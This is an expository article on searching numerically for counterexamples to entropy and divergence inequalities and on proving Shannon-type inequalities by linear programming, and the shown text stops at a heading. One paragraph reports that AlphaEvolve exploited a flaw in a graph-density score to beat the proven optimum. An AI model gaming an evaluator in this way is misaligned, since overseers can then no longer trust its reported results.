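# Testing information-theoretic inequalities by numerical search

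## Entropy inequalities and what it means for one to be tight

Information theory is the mathematical study of uncertainty and of how much one random quantity reveals about another. Claude Shannon founded it in the 1940s to study how far engineers can compress messages and how fast they can send them. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and computer science now use its measures too. Much of the theory consists of inequalities that hold for every probability distribution. For example, the uncertainty in a pair of variables never exceeds the sum of their individual uncertainties.

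People who work with these measures often guess an inequality before they can prove it. A computer can help because it can calculate both sides from a table of probabilities. It can search many distributions for a counterexample, or it can look for a derivation from proven inequalities. The significance of either result depends on a few definitions, and mostly on the role of the constant in the inequality.

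### The quantities

The entropy of a random variable X is the average information in it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)).

Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

The same formula applied to the pair (X, Y) gives the joint entropy H(X,Y), and from it comes the mutual information, the amount that X and Y share:

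I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Suppose X is a fair coin and Y is a copy of it that noise flips one time in ten. Then I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. *Do essentially conditional information inequalities have a physical meaning?* explains this in terms of codes: the best code for a pair of variables is on average no longer than two separate codes, one for each variable.

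Conditional mutual information is what X and Y share once Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is also never negative, but it can be larger than I(X;Y). For example, if X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match, then I(X;Y) = 0. Once Z is known, each toss determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit.

The remaining quantities compare two distributions P and Q on the same outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra cost of describing data from P with a code built for Q:

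D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The relative entropy D(P||Q) is zero only when P = Q, it is not symmetric, and it is infinite when some outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, take P to be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads. Then D(Q||P) is 1 bit and D(P||Q) is infinite. They differ because a single tail rules out Q, but no run of heads can completely rule out the fair coin.

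The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing P and Q with their average M = (P+Q)/2:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M).

For the same two coins it is 0.311 bits. Total variation, TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For these coins it is ½.

The factors of 1/2 in the last two formulas are conventions that vary between works. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, keep the factor in JS and drop it in total variation. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, drop both, and Polyanskiy and Wu drop only the one in JS. A constant copied from one work into a program that uses another's conventions can be wrong by a factor of 2, or of 4 where total variation appears squared. This is the first thing to check when a search seems to refute a published inequality.

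### The best constant

Many conjectures have the form

A(P) ≤ C · B(P) for every P,

where A and B are information quantities, C is a number, and P stands for whatever distribution (or pair of distributions) the two sides depend on. The best constant is the smallest C that works:

C* = sup { A(P)/B(P) : B(P) > 0 }.

The supremum, "sup", is the least number that no ratio exceeds. Some distribution may attain it, or the ratios may only approach it without reaching it. The formula leaves out distributions with B(P) = 0, which need a separate check. If A(P) is positive at any of them, no finite C works, and the best constant is infinite.

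An inequality is tight if its stated constant equals C*. If the constant is larger than C*, the inequality is true but the constant is loose. If the constant is smaller, the inequality is false, and a larger constant can make it true only if C* is finite. Slack, by contrast, is defined for a single distribution P as the gap C·B(P) − A(P).

The inequality JS ≤ C·TV bounds the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), in bits, by a constant multiple of the total variation distance (TV). Sason and Verdú proved that the smallest constant that works for every pair of distributions is C = 1. For a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads, JS is 0.311 bits and TV is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.62 and JS ≤ TV has a slack of 0.189 bits. For two distributions with no outcome in common, JS is 1 bit and TV is 1, so the slack is zero. The inequality is tight because such a pair attains equality, even though the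 coins do not.

A proof that some C works for every distribution shows that C* ≤ C, while a single distribution with ratio r shows that C* ≥ r. A numerical search tests distributions one at a time, so however long it runs, the largest ratio it finds is only a lower bound on C*. The search can refute a proposed constant by finding one distribution with a larger ratio, but failing to find one doesn't prove the constant, since such a distribution may have more outcomes than the program allowed or lie closer to the edge of the space than the search went. An argument about where the worst case must lie can rule out these possibilities, but it is already part of a proof.

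The worst case of an inequality can be hard to find by numerical search. The chi-squared divergence is χ²(P||Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), and Sason and Verdú show that D ≤ χ² in nats, with 1 as the best constant. When P is close to Q, the ratio D/χ² is close to ½, so sampling only such pairs would suggest a constant of ½. The ratio is larger when one outcome has a tiny probability ε under Q and a much smaller probability νε under P. As ε goes to zero, the ratio tends to 0.963 for ν = 0.01 and to 0.994 for ν = 0.001. It tends to 1 only when both ε and ν go to zero. Their general theorem covers a wide family of divergences, and its proof uses the same two-outcome construction, with ε going to zero, to get arbitrarily close to the best constant.

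### Pinsker's inequality

The standard example of a tight inequality that no pair of distinct distributions attains is Pinsker's inequality. In nats,

D(P||Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P,Q)².

Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ ½·D, has the form A ≤ C·B. The claim that it is tight means that the smallest valid constant is C* = ½, or equivalently that the infimum of D/TV² is 2.

The proof in Polyanskiy and Wu takes two steps. Choose the event E on which P and Q differ most, and keep only the answer to the question whether E happened. Merging outcomes in this way never increases D, and for this E it leaves TV unchanged, so it is enough to treat two coins with probabilities of heads p and q. For coins, with p > q,

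D = ∫ (p−s)/(s(1−s)) ds ≥ 4 ∫ (p−s) ds = 2(p−q)²,

where s runs from q to p. The inequality in the middle holds because s(1−s) is at most ¼. It equals ¼ only at s = ½, so the inequality is strict whenever p and q differ.

This shows that the inequality holds with the constant 2. To show that no better constant works, let P be a coin with probabilities ½+t and ½−t, and let Q be a fair coin, so that TV = t.

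| t | D (nats) | D/TV² | Slack, D − 2·TV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19274 | 2.142 | 0.0127 |
| 0.1 | 0.020136 | 2.014 | 0.00014 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020001 | 2.0001 | 0.000000013 |

For small t the ratio is about 2 + (4/3)t², so it approaches 2 as t goes to 0 but never equals it. The coin at t = 0.1 would disprove a conjecture with 2.1 in place of 2, although the coin at t = 0.3 would satisfy it.

Here the ratio of the two sides is a better measure of tightness than the slack, because the slack is small whenever both sides are small. For example, the weaker inequality D ≥ TV² has a slack of only 0.0001 at t = 0.01, even though its constant is too small by a factor of 2.

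The history of Pinsker's inequality also provides an example of a loose constant. Sason and Verdú report that the inequality does not appear in Pinsker's book, although two of the bounds there combine to give D ≥ TV²/102. They credit the sharp version to Csiszár and Kullback, and say that Kemperman found it independently a little later. Reid and Williamson instead credit Pinsker with the sharp version. The constant 1/102 is smaller than the sharp constant by a factor of 204, so a numerical search for a counterexample would have failed by a wide margin every time. Such a search should fail when the inequality is true, but so wide a margin also suggests that the constant can be improved.

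A search over too narrow a class can err in the other direction, by suggesting a bound that is too strong to hold in general. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a short proof of a result by Ordentlich and Weinberger that when Q is the coin (1−q, q), the best constant in place of 2 is ln((1−q)/q)/(1−2q). This is about 2.75 at q = 0.1. If a program keeps Q fixed at (0.9, 0.1) and varies only P, it will correctly find that D/TV² never drops below about 2.75, and the person running it might conjecture that D ≥ 2.7·TV² for every Q. That conjecture is false because D/TV² can be arbitrarily close to 2 when Q is a fair coin.

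"Tight" has a second use in the literature, and by that standard Pinsker's inequality fails. Reid and Williamson call it "known not to be tight" because they ask for the smallest possible D at each value of TV, which is a whole curve instead of one number. Of the improvements they list, one by Topsøe becomes, with TV as defined above,

D ≥ 2·TV² + (4/9)·TV⁴ + (32/135)·TV⁶.

At TV = 0.3 this gives D ≥ 0.18377. The coin in the table has D = 0.19274 there, but the coins (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) are also 0.3 apart and have D = 0.18379, so the coin in the table is not the worst case. The smallest possible D at TV = 0.3 is therefore between 0.18377 and 0.18379. The extra terms do not change the best constant, because they vanish faster than TV² as TV goes to zero.

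Even with the best constant, the slack can make bounds much weaker in practice. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares bounds on an unknown error rate p, given an observed rate, and finds that Pinsker's inequality is much looser than solving for p directly when the observed rate is small. Suppose the observed rate is 0 and the divergence from it to p is known to be at most 0.01 nats. Solving directly gives p ≤ 0.00995, while Pinsker's inequality gives p ≤ 0.071, which is about seven times larger.

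### Inequalities that no constant can save

Pinsker's inequality has no converse that bounds D from above in terms of TV. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that total variation can be arbitrarily close to zero while the divergence is infinite. This happens when P gives a small probability ε to an outcome that Q excludes. There is still no upper bound if we consider only finite values of D. If Q gives that outcome probability e^(−1/ε²), D is finite but roughly 1/ε. It is 9.7 nats at ε = 0.1 and 99.9 nats at ε = 0.01.

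A search could miss this if the program keeps probabilities away from zero, as programs often do to avoid dividing by zero. For finite sets of outcomes, Sason and Verdú quote a bound by Csiszár and Talata that amounts to D ≤ 4·TV²/m in nats, where m is the smallest probability in Q. With a floor of 0.01, the ratio D/TV² cannot exceed 400, so the search would suggest a finite constant for an inequality that has none. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls*, obtain a partial result in the reverse direction. They fix Q and bound the smallest divergence among all P at least a given distance away, rather than the divergence of every such P.

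Sometimes one distribution is enough to rule out every constant. The conjecture I(X;Y|Z) ≤ C·I(X;Y) fails at the two coins and their match indicator, where the left side is 1 bit and the right side is zero whatever C is. In other cases it takes a whole family. *Do essentially conditional information inequalities have a physical meaning?* studies, among others, the inequality

I(L;R) ≤ I(L;R|X) + I(L;R|Y) + λ·I(X;Y) + μ·I(X;Y|L).

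If I(X;Y) and I(X;Y|L) are both zero, the last two terms vanish, and Zhang and Yeung proved the resulting inequality in 1997. The question is whether some fixed λ and μ make the full inequality true without that condition.

The counterexample uses a plane whose coordinates come from a finite field, a number system with only q elements. L is a random non-vertical line, X and Y are two random points on it, and R is a random parabola that meets L at exactly those points. L and R share 1 − 1/q bits of information, because only about half of all pairs of a non-vertical line and a parabola meet. Every term on the right-hand side is zero except λ·I(X;Y), which equals λ·(log₂ q)/q, so λ must be at least (q−1)/log₂ q. This bound is about 15 for q = 101 and about 101 for q = 1009, and it grows without limit. A single q refutes only the values of λ below its bound, so it cannot show whether the inequality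 holds for a larger λ.

### Two kinds of test

A search over distributions can raise the lower bound on C*, and anyone can check the result by computing both sides of the inequality for the best distribution found. A search over proofs can lower the upper bound by finding a combination of known inequalities that adds up to the conjectured one. For inequalities between joint entropies, the proof search uses the entropy vector, which lists the entropy of every nonempty subset of the variables, instead of the probabilities.

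## Searching for distributions that break an inequality

A program searches for a distribution that breaks the inequality by changing the numbers in a table of probabilities, recomputing both sides, and keeping the changes that bring the inequality closer to failing.

The false claim I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y) makes a good first test because it has a familiar counterexample. In it, X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z = X xor Y, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

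### The steps of a search

The researcher first decides how many values each variable can take. If X, Y and Z have two values each, there are eight joint outcomes and so eight unknown probabilities. These have to stay non-negative and add up to 1, which is awkward for an optimiser that moves numbers freely. The usual solution is the softmax formula, which turns any eight real numbers θ₁, …, θ₈ into valid probabilities:

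p_i = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ₁) + … + exp(θ₈)).

The next choice is the objective, the quantity that the program tries to make as large as possible. Here it can be the difference between the two sides:

F = I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Y) = H(X,Y) + H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X) − H(Y) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z).

The program computes the slope of F with respect to each θ, moves all eight numbers a small step uphill, and repeats. People sometimes call this adversarial search, because every step makes the violation worse.

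If the search starts with all the θ equal, the eight outcomes are equally likely and both informations are zero. Zero is the lowest value either can take, so F has no slope in any direction and the program never moves, even though F can reach 1 bit elsewhere. Starting from many random points avoids this problem and gives some protection against local optima, which are distributions that no small change improves but that are not the best overall.

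A successful run ends with four probabilities close to ¼ and four close to 0. The researcher then rechecks this distribution outside the program. In this case, the researcher can replace the decimals with exactly ¼ and 0, which gives the two coins and their xor. This exact example disproves the claim regardless of how the program found it.

The ratio of the two sides would be a poor objective for this claim because I(X;Y) is zero at the answer. A ratio is more useful when the best constant is unknown, because a difference tests only one proposed constant at a time. A difference can also be too small to detect when both sides are small. For example, the claim D ≥ 2.01·TV², which is Pinsker's inequality with a slightly larger constant, is false, but Topsøe's refinement implies that no pair of distributions breaks it by more than 0.00006 nats. A program that ignores violations below 0.0001 nats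 to allow for rounding errors would accept the claim.

### Why uniform sampling is weak

The simplest search draws distributions at random and checks each one. This easily finds violations of the xor claim. If the program draws uniformly from all tables of eight probabilities, I(X;Y|Z) averages 0.120 bits and I(X;Y) averages 0.074 bits. The average difference of 0.046 bits is far below the 1-bit violation that gradient search can reach.

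Other inequalities fail only at unusual distributions. A standard example is Ingleton's inequality for four variables:

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D).

Researchers measure how badly a distribution violates the Ingleton inequality by its Ingleton score, which is the right side minus the left side, all divided by the joint entropy of the four variables. A negative score is a violation. One distribution with four outcomes has a score of −0.0894. But if a program draws uniformly from all distributions of four binary variables, the right side is on average 0.148 bits larger than the left.

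One reason is that uniform samples spread the probability too evenly. In a uniform sample over k outcomes, any single probability p has density (k−1)(1−p)^(k−2). Averaging −p ln p over that density and summing over the k outcomes gives a mean entropy of H_k − 1 nats, where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k is the k-th harmonic number. For the 16 outcomes of four binary variables, the mean is 2.38 nats and the maximum is 2.77. A distribution on only four outcomes has at most 1.39 nats. The chance that some four of the 16 outcomes together have at least 90% of the probability in a uniform sample is less than one in a million.

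One remedy is to sample from a sparse prior, so that most distributions drawn put most of their probability on a few outcomes. Uniform sampling is the Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, and a smaller α gives sparser samples. With α = 0.1, the mean entropy over 16 outcomes falls to 1.17 nats, slightly more than the entropy of three equally likely outcomes.

Gradient search can also move towards sparse distributions, but softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero. The derivative of p_i with respect to θ_i is p_i(1 − p_i), so θ_i has less effect on p_i as p_i approaches zero. A run can therefore stop while several probabilities that should be zero are still slightly positive. The researcher can delete those outcomes and run the search again on the rest.

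### Listing the supports

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. A program can list every support of a given size and optimise the probabilities on each one, so the optimiser doesn't have to find which probabilities should be zero. *Mapping the Region of Entropic Vectors with Support Enumeration & Information Geometry* (Liu and Walsh, 2015) does this for four variables. The idea came from earlier numerical searches, in which the extreme distributions had many zero probabilities.

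Duplicates would make the list far too long. Entropy doesn't depend on the names of a variable's values, so a variable on k outcomes is a way of dividing those outcomes into groups. There are 15 ways to divide four outcomes, and so 1,365 ways to choose four different variables. Many of these choices are the same after renumbering the outcomes. In others, two outcomes agree on all four variables, so the support has fewer than four outcomes. Removing these duplicates leaves 75 supports.

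| Outcomes in the support | Distinct supports | Supports that can violate Ingleton's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,665 | 29 |
| 6 | 105,726 | 1,255 |
| 7 | 5,107,735 | 60,996 |

Liu and Walsh minimised the Ingleton score on each support with a fine grid and gradient steps. The only four-outcome support that can violate the inequality consists of the possible values of two bits, their OR and their AND. Its score is −0.061 when the outcomes are equally likely, and adjusting the probabilities lowers it to −0.0894. Of the 29 five-outcome supports, 28 reach the same minimum, but only as one probability shrinks to zero, which reduces them to the four-outcome support. The remaining support gets no lower than −0.024.

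Liu and Walsh conclude that no support with up to seven outcomes has a lower score than the four-outcome one. In one sentence, they write that 58 six-outcome supports have strictly lower scores, which contradicts that conclusion and is probably a slip. They enumerated every support of these sizes, but they found the minimum on each support with a numerical optimiser, which may have missed a lower value.

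A search with one objective tests only one inequality, so Liu and Walsh generated more than 1,000 random objectives and optimised each over the violating supports with up to six outcomes. They then took the region where all Shannon-type inequalities hold but Ingleton's fails, and estimated how much of it the resulting entropy vectors and their mixtures filled. Four-outcome supports filled 55.9% of its volume, and allowing five and six outcomes raised this to 57.1% and 57.8%. The known inequalities excluded only 3.5%, so nearly two fifths of the region remained undecided.

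### Ready-made distributions

Some searches need no optimiser because they test a list of distributions with known entropies. In *Relationships Among Bounds for the Region of Entropic Vectors in Four Variables* (2010), Walsh and Weber studied four variables that each have at most 1 bit of entropy. The Shannon-type inequalities then confine the entropy vector to a 15-dimensional solid with flat faces and 206 corners. They found that binary variables attain 67 of the corners. Another 133 need two bits per variable, which gives twice the corner's entropies. All these constructions use only fair bits and xor. No distribution attains the remaining six corners, each of which violates Ingleton's inequality.

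This gives a quick test for any proposed linear inequality between the joint entropies of four variables. If the inequality fails anywhere in the solid, it fails at a corner. If it fails at one of the 200 attainable corners, the matching construction is a counterexample. One such construction is the two coins and their xor, with a constant as the fourth variable. The hard cases are inequalities that fail only at some of the other six corners, as Ingleton's does.

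Finite groups provide many more distributions. The program chooses a subgroup of a finite group G for each variable and picks an element g of G uniformly at random. Each variable's value is the coset of its subgroup that contains g. The joint entropy of several variables is log(|G|/|H|), where H is the intersection of their subgroups. The program only has to count elements, so it can compare entropies without rounding errors. The xor example comes from the group of pairs of bits, which has four elements and three subgroups of size two. Each variable has log₂(4/2) = 1 bit of entropy, and each pair of variables has log₂(4/1) = 2 bits.

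Liu and Walsh cite a result by Chan that, given unlimited computing power, distributions of a similar uniform kind would be enough to map the whole region of entropy vectors. The choice of group still matters, because Abelian groups, where the order of multiplication makes no difference, cannot violate Ingleton's inequality, as Alam, Thakor and Abbas (2018) note in *On Enumerating Distributions for Associated Vectors in the Entropy Space*.

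### Searching towards a target

A researcher can also start from an entropy vector that would break the conjecture and look for a distribution that produces it. For linear inequalities, only the direction of the vector matters, because multiplying all the entropies by the same positive number does not change whether the inequality holds.

Alam and colleagues wrote a randomised local search for this purpose. The program picks two outcomes at random, pools their probabilities, and divides the total between them in a new random proportion. It keeps the change if the new entropy vector is closer in angle to the target. It stops when the angle is small enough or after a set number of consecutive failed attempts. A single step can shrink a probability almost to zero, which softmax can do only gradually.

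They ran the program 200 times for each of three targets, always with four binary variables. Two of the targets were entropy vectors of known distributions. Most runs ended very close to them, but a few stopped noticeably further away, even though an exact solution existed. The third target, the Vámos polymatroid, is one of the six corners that no distribution attains. Those runs ended in two clusters, and the best run came within 1.4 degrees of the target. The distance at which a run stops therefore does not reliably show whether the target is attainable.

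The same kind of search, with the Ingleton score as the objective, reached −0.089373 on binary variables, matching the result Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger obtained with Newton's method. The paper also reports scores near −0.0925, but these come from transforming the entropy vector afterwards, not directly from a distribution.

### Searches inside searches

Some conjectures claim that for every distribution P there is some Q, such as an added variable, with B(P,Q) ≤ C·A(P). The search then needs two loops. The outer loop looks for a P that breaks the inequality, and for each P the inner loop looks for a Q that satisfies it. One example is a conjecture from 2025 and 2026 about latent variables, which are added variables that explain how the observed ones are related.

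If the inner loop stops too early, the search produces false counterexamples. Suppose that C·A(P) is 0.12 bits and the smallest possible B(P,Q) is 0.10 bits, but the inner optimiser stops at 0.13. The program will report a violation that doesn't exist. The outer loop makes such errors more likely, because it moves towards distributions on which the inner optimiser does badly. Recomputing B(P,Q) with more digits doesn't help. To confirm the counterexample, the researcher has to prove that no other Q gives a smaller B(P,Q).

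### Rounding errors and size

Computed ratios become unreliable when both sides of the inequality approach zero. For Pinsker's inequality, a program that maximises TV²/D moves towards pairs of distributions for which both quantities approach zero. If a coin with probabilities ½ ± t is compared with a fair coin, the true D at t = 10⁻⁹ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and rounding the two probabilities can shift the computed D by nearly 10⁻¹⁶. The computed ratio is then mostly noise, and a program that maximises it will select the pair with the largest error. The researcher can set a minimum size for the denominator, compute with more digits, or work out the limit by algebra.

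Mutual informations have a similar problem because they are differences between much larger entropies. Walsh and Weber print the entropy vector of a randomly chosen distribution on four bits as an example of a violation of Ingleton's inequality. Their figures have four decimals and give a violation of 0.0004 bits. The calculation adds and subtracts ten entropies, each with a rounding error of up to 0.00005 bits, so the total error could be as large as 0.0005 bits, and the printed figures don't prove the violation. The OR and AND example shows that binary violations exist, but in a close case researchers should publish the probabilities so that others can recompute the result to any precision.

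The size of the probability table also limits these searches. A joint distribution of n variables with m values each has mⁿ − 1 free parameters. For four variables, this is 15 when m = 2, 255 when m = 4 and 4,095 when m = 8. Alam and colleagues went no further than m = 5, which gives 624. Listing supports also quickly gets harder. For five variables, the number of distinct supports rises from 132 with four outcomes to 3.9 million with six.

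### Programs that write the search

Researchers can also have a machine design the search. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, maintains a population of programs. A large language model rewrites some of the better ones, a fixed evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the next round builds on those that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. When they wanted a good example of some object, they usually evolved programs that search for one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of fast trials.

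One of the 67 problems concerns the entropies of sums and differences. X and Y take finitely many real values and may depend on each other, and the question is how small C can be in

H(X−Y) ≤ C · max{H(X), H(Y), H(X+Y)}.

The problem comes from work on the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the dimension of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. A distribution on three outcomes already gives a good lower bound on C. If (X,Y) is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), then X, Y and X+Y each take one value with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, so each has 0.918 bits of entropy. The difference X−Y takes three equally likely values and has 1.585 bits, so C is at least 1.585/0.918, or about 1.726. The problem was originally about the sizes of finite sets, but Lemm (2014) used its entropy form to construct better examples in *New counterexamples for sums-differences*.

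A second version adds H(X+2Y) to the maximum, which can only lower the ratio. In the three-outcome example, X+2Y also takes three equally likely values, so the ratio falls to 1. A good example for this version therefore has to look quite different.

| Entropies in the maximum | Lower bound before | Lower bound after AlphaEvolve | Upper bound at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, X+Y | 1.77898 | higher only in the eighth decimal | 11/6 ≈ 1.8333 |
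| X, Y, X+Y, X+2Y | 1.61226 | 1.668 | 7/4 = 1.75 |

In the second version, the search closed about two fifths of the gap between the bounds. The team then had AlphaEvolve write code for hundreds of other combinations of X and Y at once, and the resulting distributions resembled discrete bell curves. This led to a theorem about the first version with H(X−Y) replaced by H(X + (a/b)Y), where a/b is a fraction in lowest terms other than 0 or 1. The best constant then lies between 2 − c₂/log(2+|a|+|b|) and 2 − c₁/log(2+|a|+|b|) for some fixed positive c₁ and c₂.

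Better distributions could not lower the upper bounds. *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent* (Farnamfar, 2026) reduced the upper bound for the first version to 1.82635, slightly below Tomar's earlier bound of 1.82730. Farnamfar's AI agents searched for proofs instead of distributions. The lower bound is still about 1.779.

An evolved program can also exploit a mistake in the scoring. In a problem about how few triangles a graph can have at each edge density, Georgiev and colleagues scored a set of 100 graphs by plotting them as points, joining the points with straight lines, and measuring the area underneath. The true boundary is curved, so the lines could pass through combinations that no graph attains. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that they did, and got a better score than the proven optimum. The team fixed the score by replacing the straight lines with bounds that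 hold for every graph. The entropy problem doesn't have this weakness, because the entropy ratio of any distribution is a valid lower bound on C. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026), which tests another program-writing system on the second version, scores each distribution by this ratio.

An evolved search can stall well short of the best value. In a separate problem about the sizes of sum and difference sets, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 integers, and then to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265. Explicit constructions soon reached 1.173050, and *Sums and differences of sets* (Zheng, 2025) raised the bound to 1.173077 with a sequence of sets that approaches this value.

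## Linear programming and automated provers for Shannon-type inequalities

Lowering the upper bound on a best constant requires a proof. A computer can often find one if both sides of the inequality are weighted sums of entropies. In 1997 the information theorist Raymond Yeung showed how to turn this search into a linear program, a problem in which a solver minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them.

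### Entropy vectors and elemental inequalities

The unknowns are the entries of the entropy vector, one joint entropy for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets of n variables. For three variables, the vector is

h = (H(X), H(Y), H(Z), H(X,Y), H(X,Z), H(Y,Z), H(X,Y,Z)).

If X and Y are independent fair coins and Z = X xor Y, the entropy vector is (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2). The vector's length depends on the number of variables but not on how many values each can take, so a proof about entropy vectors covers distributions of every size.

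Conditional entropies and mutual informations are sums and differences of these coordinates. For example, H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y). Requiring all of them to be non-negative gives a long list of inequalities, but many are redundant. H(X) ≥ 0 follows from H(X|Y) ≥ 0 and I(X;Y) ≥ 0, because H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y). Yeung found the shortest list that implies all the others. Its members are the elemental inequalities, and they have two forms:

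- H(Xᵢ | all the other variables) ≥ 0
- I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ | X_K) ≥ 0, where K is any set of the remaining variables, including the empty set

There are n inequalities of the first form. The second form has C(n,2) pairs of variables and 2ⁿ⁻² choices of K for each pair, so the total is n + C(n,2)·2ⁿ⁻². For three variables, the nine elemental inequalities are H(X|Y,Z) ≥ 0, H(Y|X,Z) ≥ 0, H(Z|X,Y) ≥ 0, I(X;Y) ≥ 0, I(X;Z) ≥ 0, I(Y;Z) ≥ 0, I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0, I(X;Z|Y) ≥ 0 and I(Y;Z|X) ≥ 0.

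| Variables | Joint entropies | Elemental inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 28 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 11,530 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 67,596 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 860,175 |

The vectors that satisfy all the elemental inequalities form a cone, which means adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another vector in the cone. The cone contains every entropy vector and some other vectors, such as the six unattainable corners that Walsh and Weber found for four variables.

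### The linear program and its certificate

Any proposed linear inequality can be written as b·h ≥ 0, where b is a list of coefficients. Yeung's method minimises b·h over the cone. The minimum cannot be above zero, because the cone contains the zero vector. If b·h is negative for some vector in the cone, scaling that vector up makes b·h arbitrarily negative, so there is no minimum. The solver can therefore return only zero or minus infinity.

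If the minimum is zero, the inequality holds everywhere in the cone and so for every distribution. *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (Guo, Yeung and Gao, 2024) states that the inequality is Shannon-type if and only if the minimum is zero.

Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual, and here the dual solution is a proof that people can check. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, which *Proving Information Inequalities and Identities with Symbolic Computation* (Guo, Yeung and Gao, 2022) applies to entropies. Either b·h is a sum of elemental quantities with non-negative multipliers, or some vector in the cone makes b·h negative, but not both. In the first case, the multipliers are the certificate, which can be checked by multiplying each elemental quantity by its multiplier, adding the results and comparing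 the coefficients with b.

The case of two variables is small enough to do by hand. Gattegno and Permuter (2017), in *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities*, write out its three elemental quantities as coefficients of H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y):

H(X|Y) = (0, −1, 1)

H(Y|X) = (−1, 0, 1)

I(X;Y) = (1, 1, −1)

The claim H(X) + H(Y) ≤ 2·H(X,Y) has b = (−1, −1, 2). This vector is the sum of the rows for H(X|Y) and H(Y|X), so the multipliers 1, 1 and 0 prove the claim.

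The claim 2·I(X;Y) ≤ H(X) has b = (−1, −2, 2). The only combination of the three rows that equals b is H(X|Y) − I(X;Y), which has a negative multiplier, so there is no certificate. Farkas' lemma then guarantees that some vector in the cone violates the claim. One such vector is (1, 1, 1), which gives b·h = −1. It is the entropy vector of a fair coin X and an exact copy Y, so the claim is false. With more variables, the vector that the solver finds may not be the entropy vector of any distribution, so a failed proof does not by itself refute an inequality.

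### Adding conditions such as Markov chains

Many inequalities hold only under a condition, most commonly that three variables form a Markov chain X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y. For example, X could be a document, Y a scan of it and Z a photocopy of the scan. The condition is I(X;Z|Y) = 0, which is linear in the joint entropies, so the researcher can add it to the program as a constraint. Independence is also a linear condition, and so is functional dependence, since Z is a function of X and Y exactly when H(Z|X,Y) = 0.

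The data processing inequality says that in such a chain I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so the photocopy holds no more information about the document than the scan does. To prove it, split I(X;Y,Z) in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Rearranging gives

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) = I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Z|Y).

The last term is zero by the Markov condition and the term before it is never negative, so the inequality holds. In the certificate, I(X;Y|Z) has the multiplier 1 and the condition has the multiplier −1. A condition can have a negative multiplier because the quantity it constrains is zero.

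The certificate also bounds how far the data processing inequality can fail when its condition holds only approximately. Every distribution satisfies I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), so if I(X;Z|Y) is 0.01 bits, the inequality can fail by at most 0.01 bits. Any inequality that the linear program proves from equations of this kind has a similar extension, because the multipliers in the certificate are finite. The 1997 inequality of Zhang and Yeung about L, R, X and Y has no such extension, because the lines and parabolas rule out every finite λ. The linear program therefore cannot prove this inequality, although it is true.

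Longer chains are harder to do by hand. For A → B → C → D, the inequality I(A;D) ≤ I(B;C) holds, and Gattegno and Permuter extract a proof from the dual solution. It amounts to this identity:

I(B;C) + I(A;C|B) + I(A,B;D|C) = I(A;D) + I(B;C|A) + I(A;C|D) + I(B;D|A,C).

The last two terms on the left are zero because of the chain. The three terms after I(A;D) on the right are elemental, so they are never negative. Guo and colleagues' 2022 paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, as I(A;D) ≥ I(B;C) in our notation. That version fails when A and D are constants and B = C is a fair coin.

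### Finding the best constant that Shannon-type inequalities can prove

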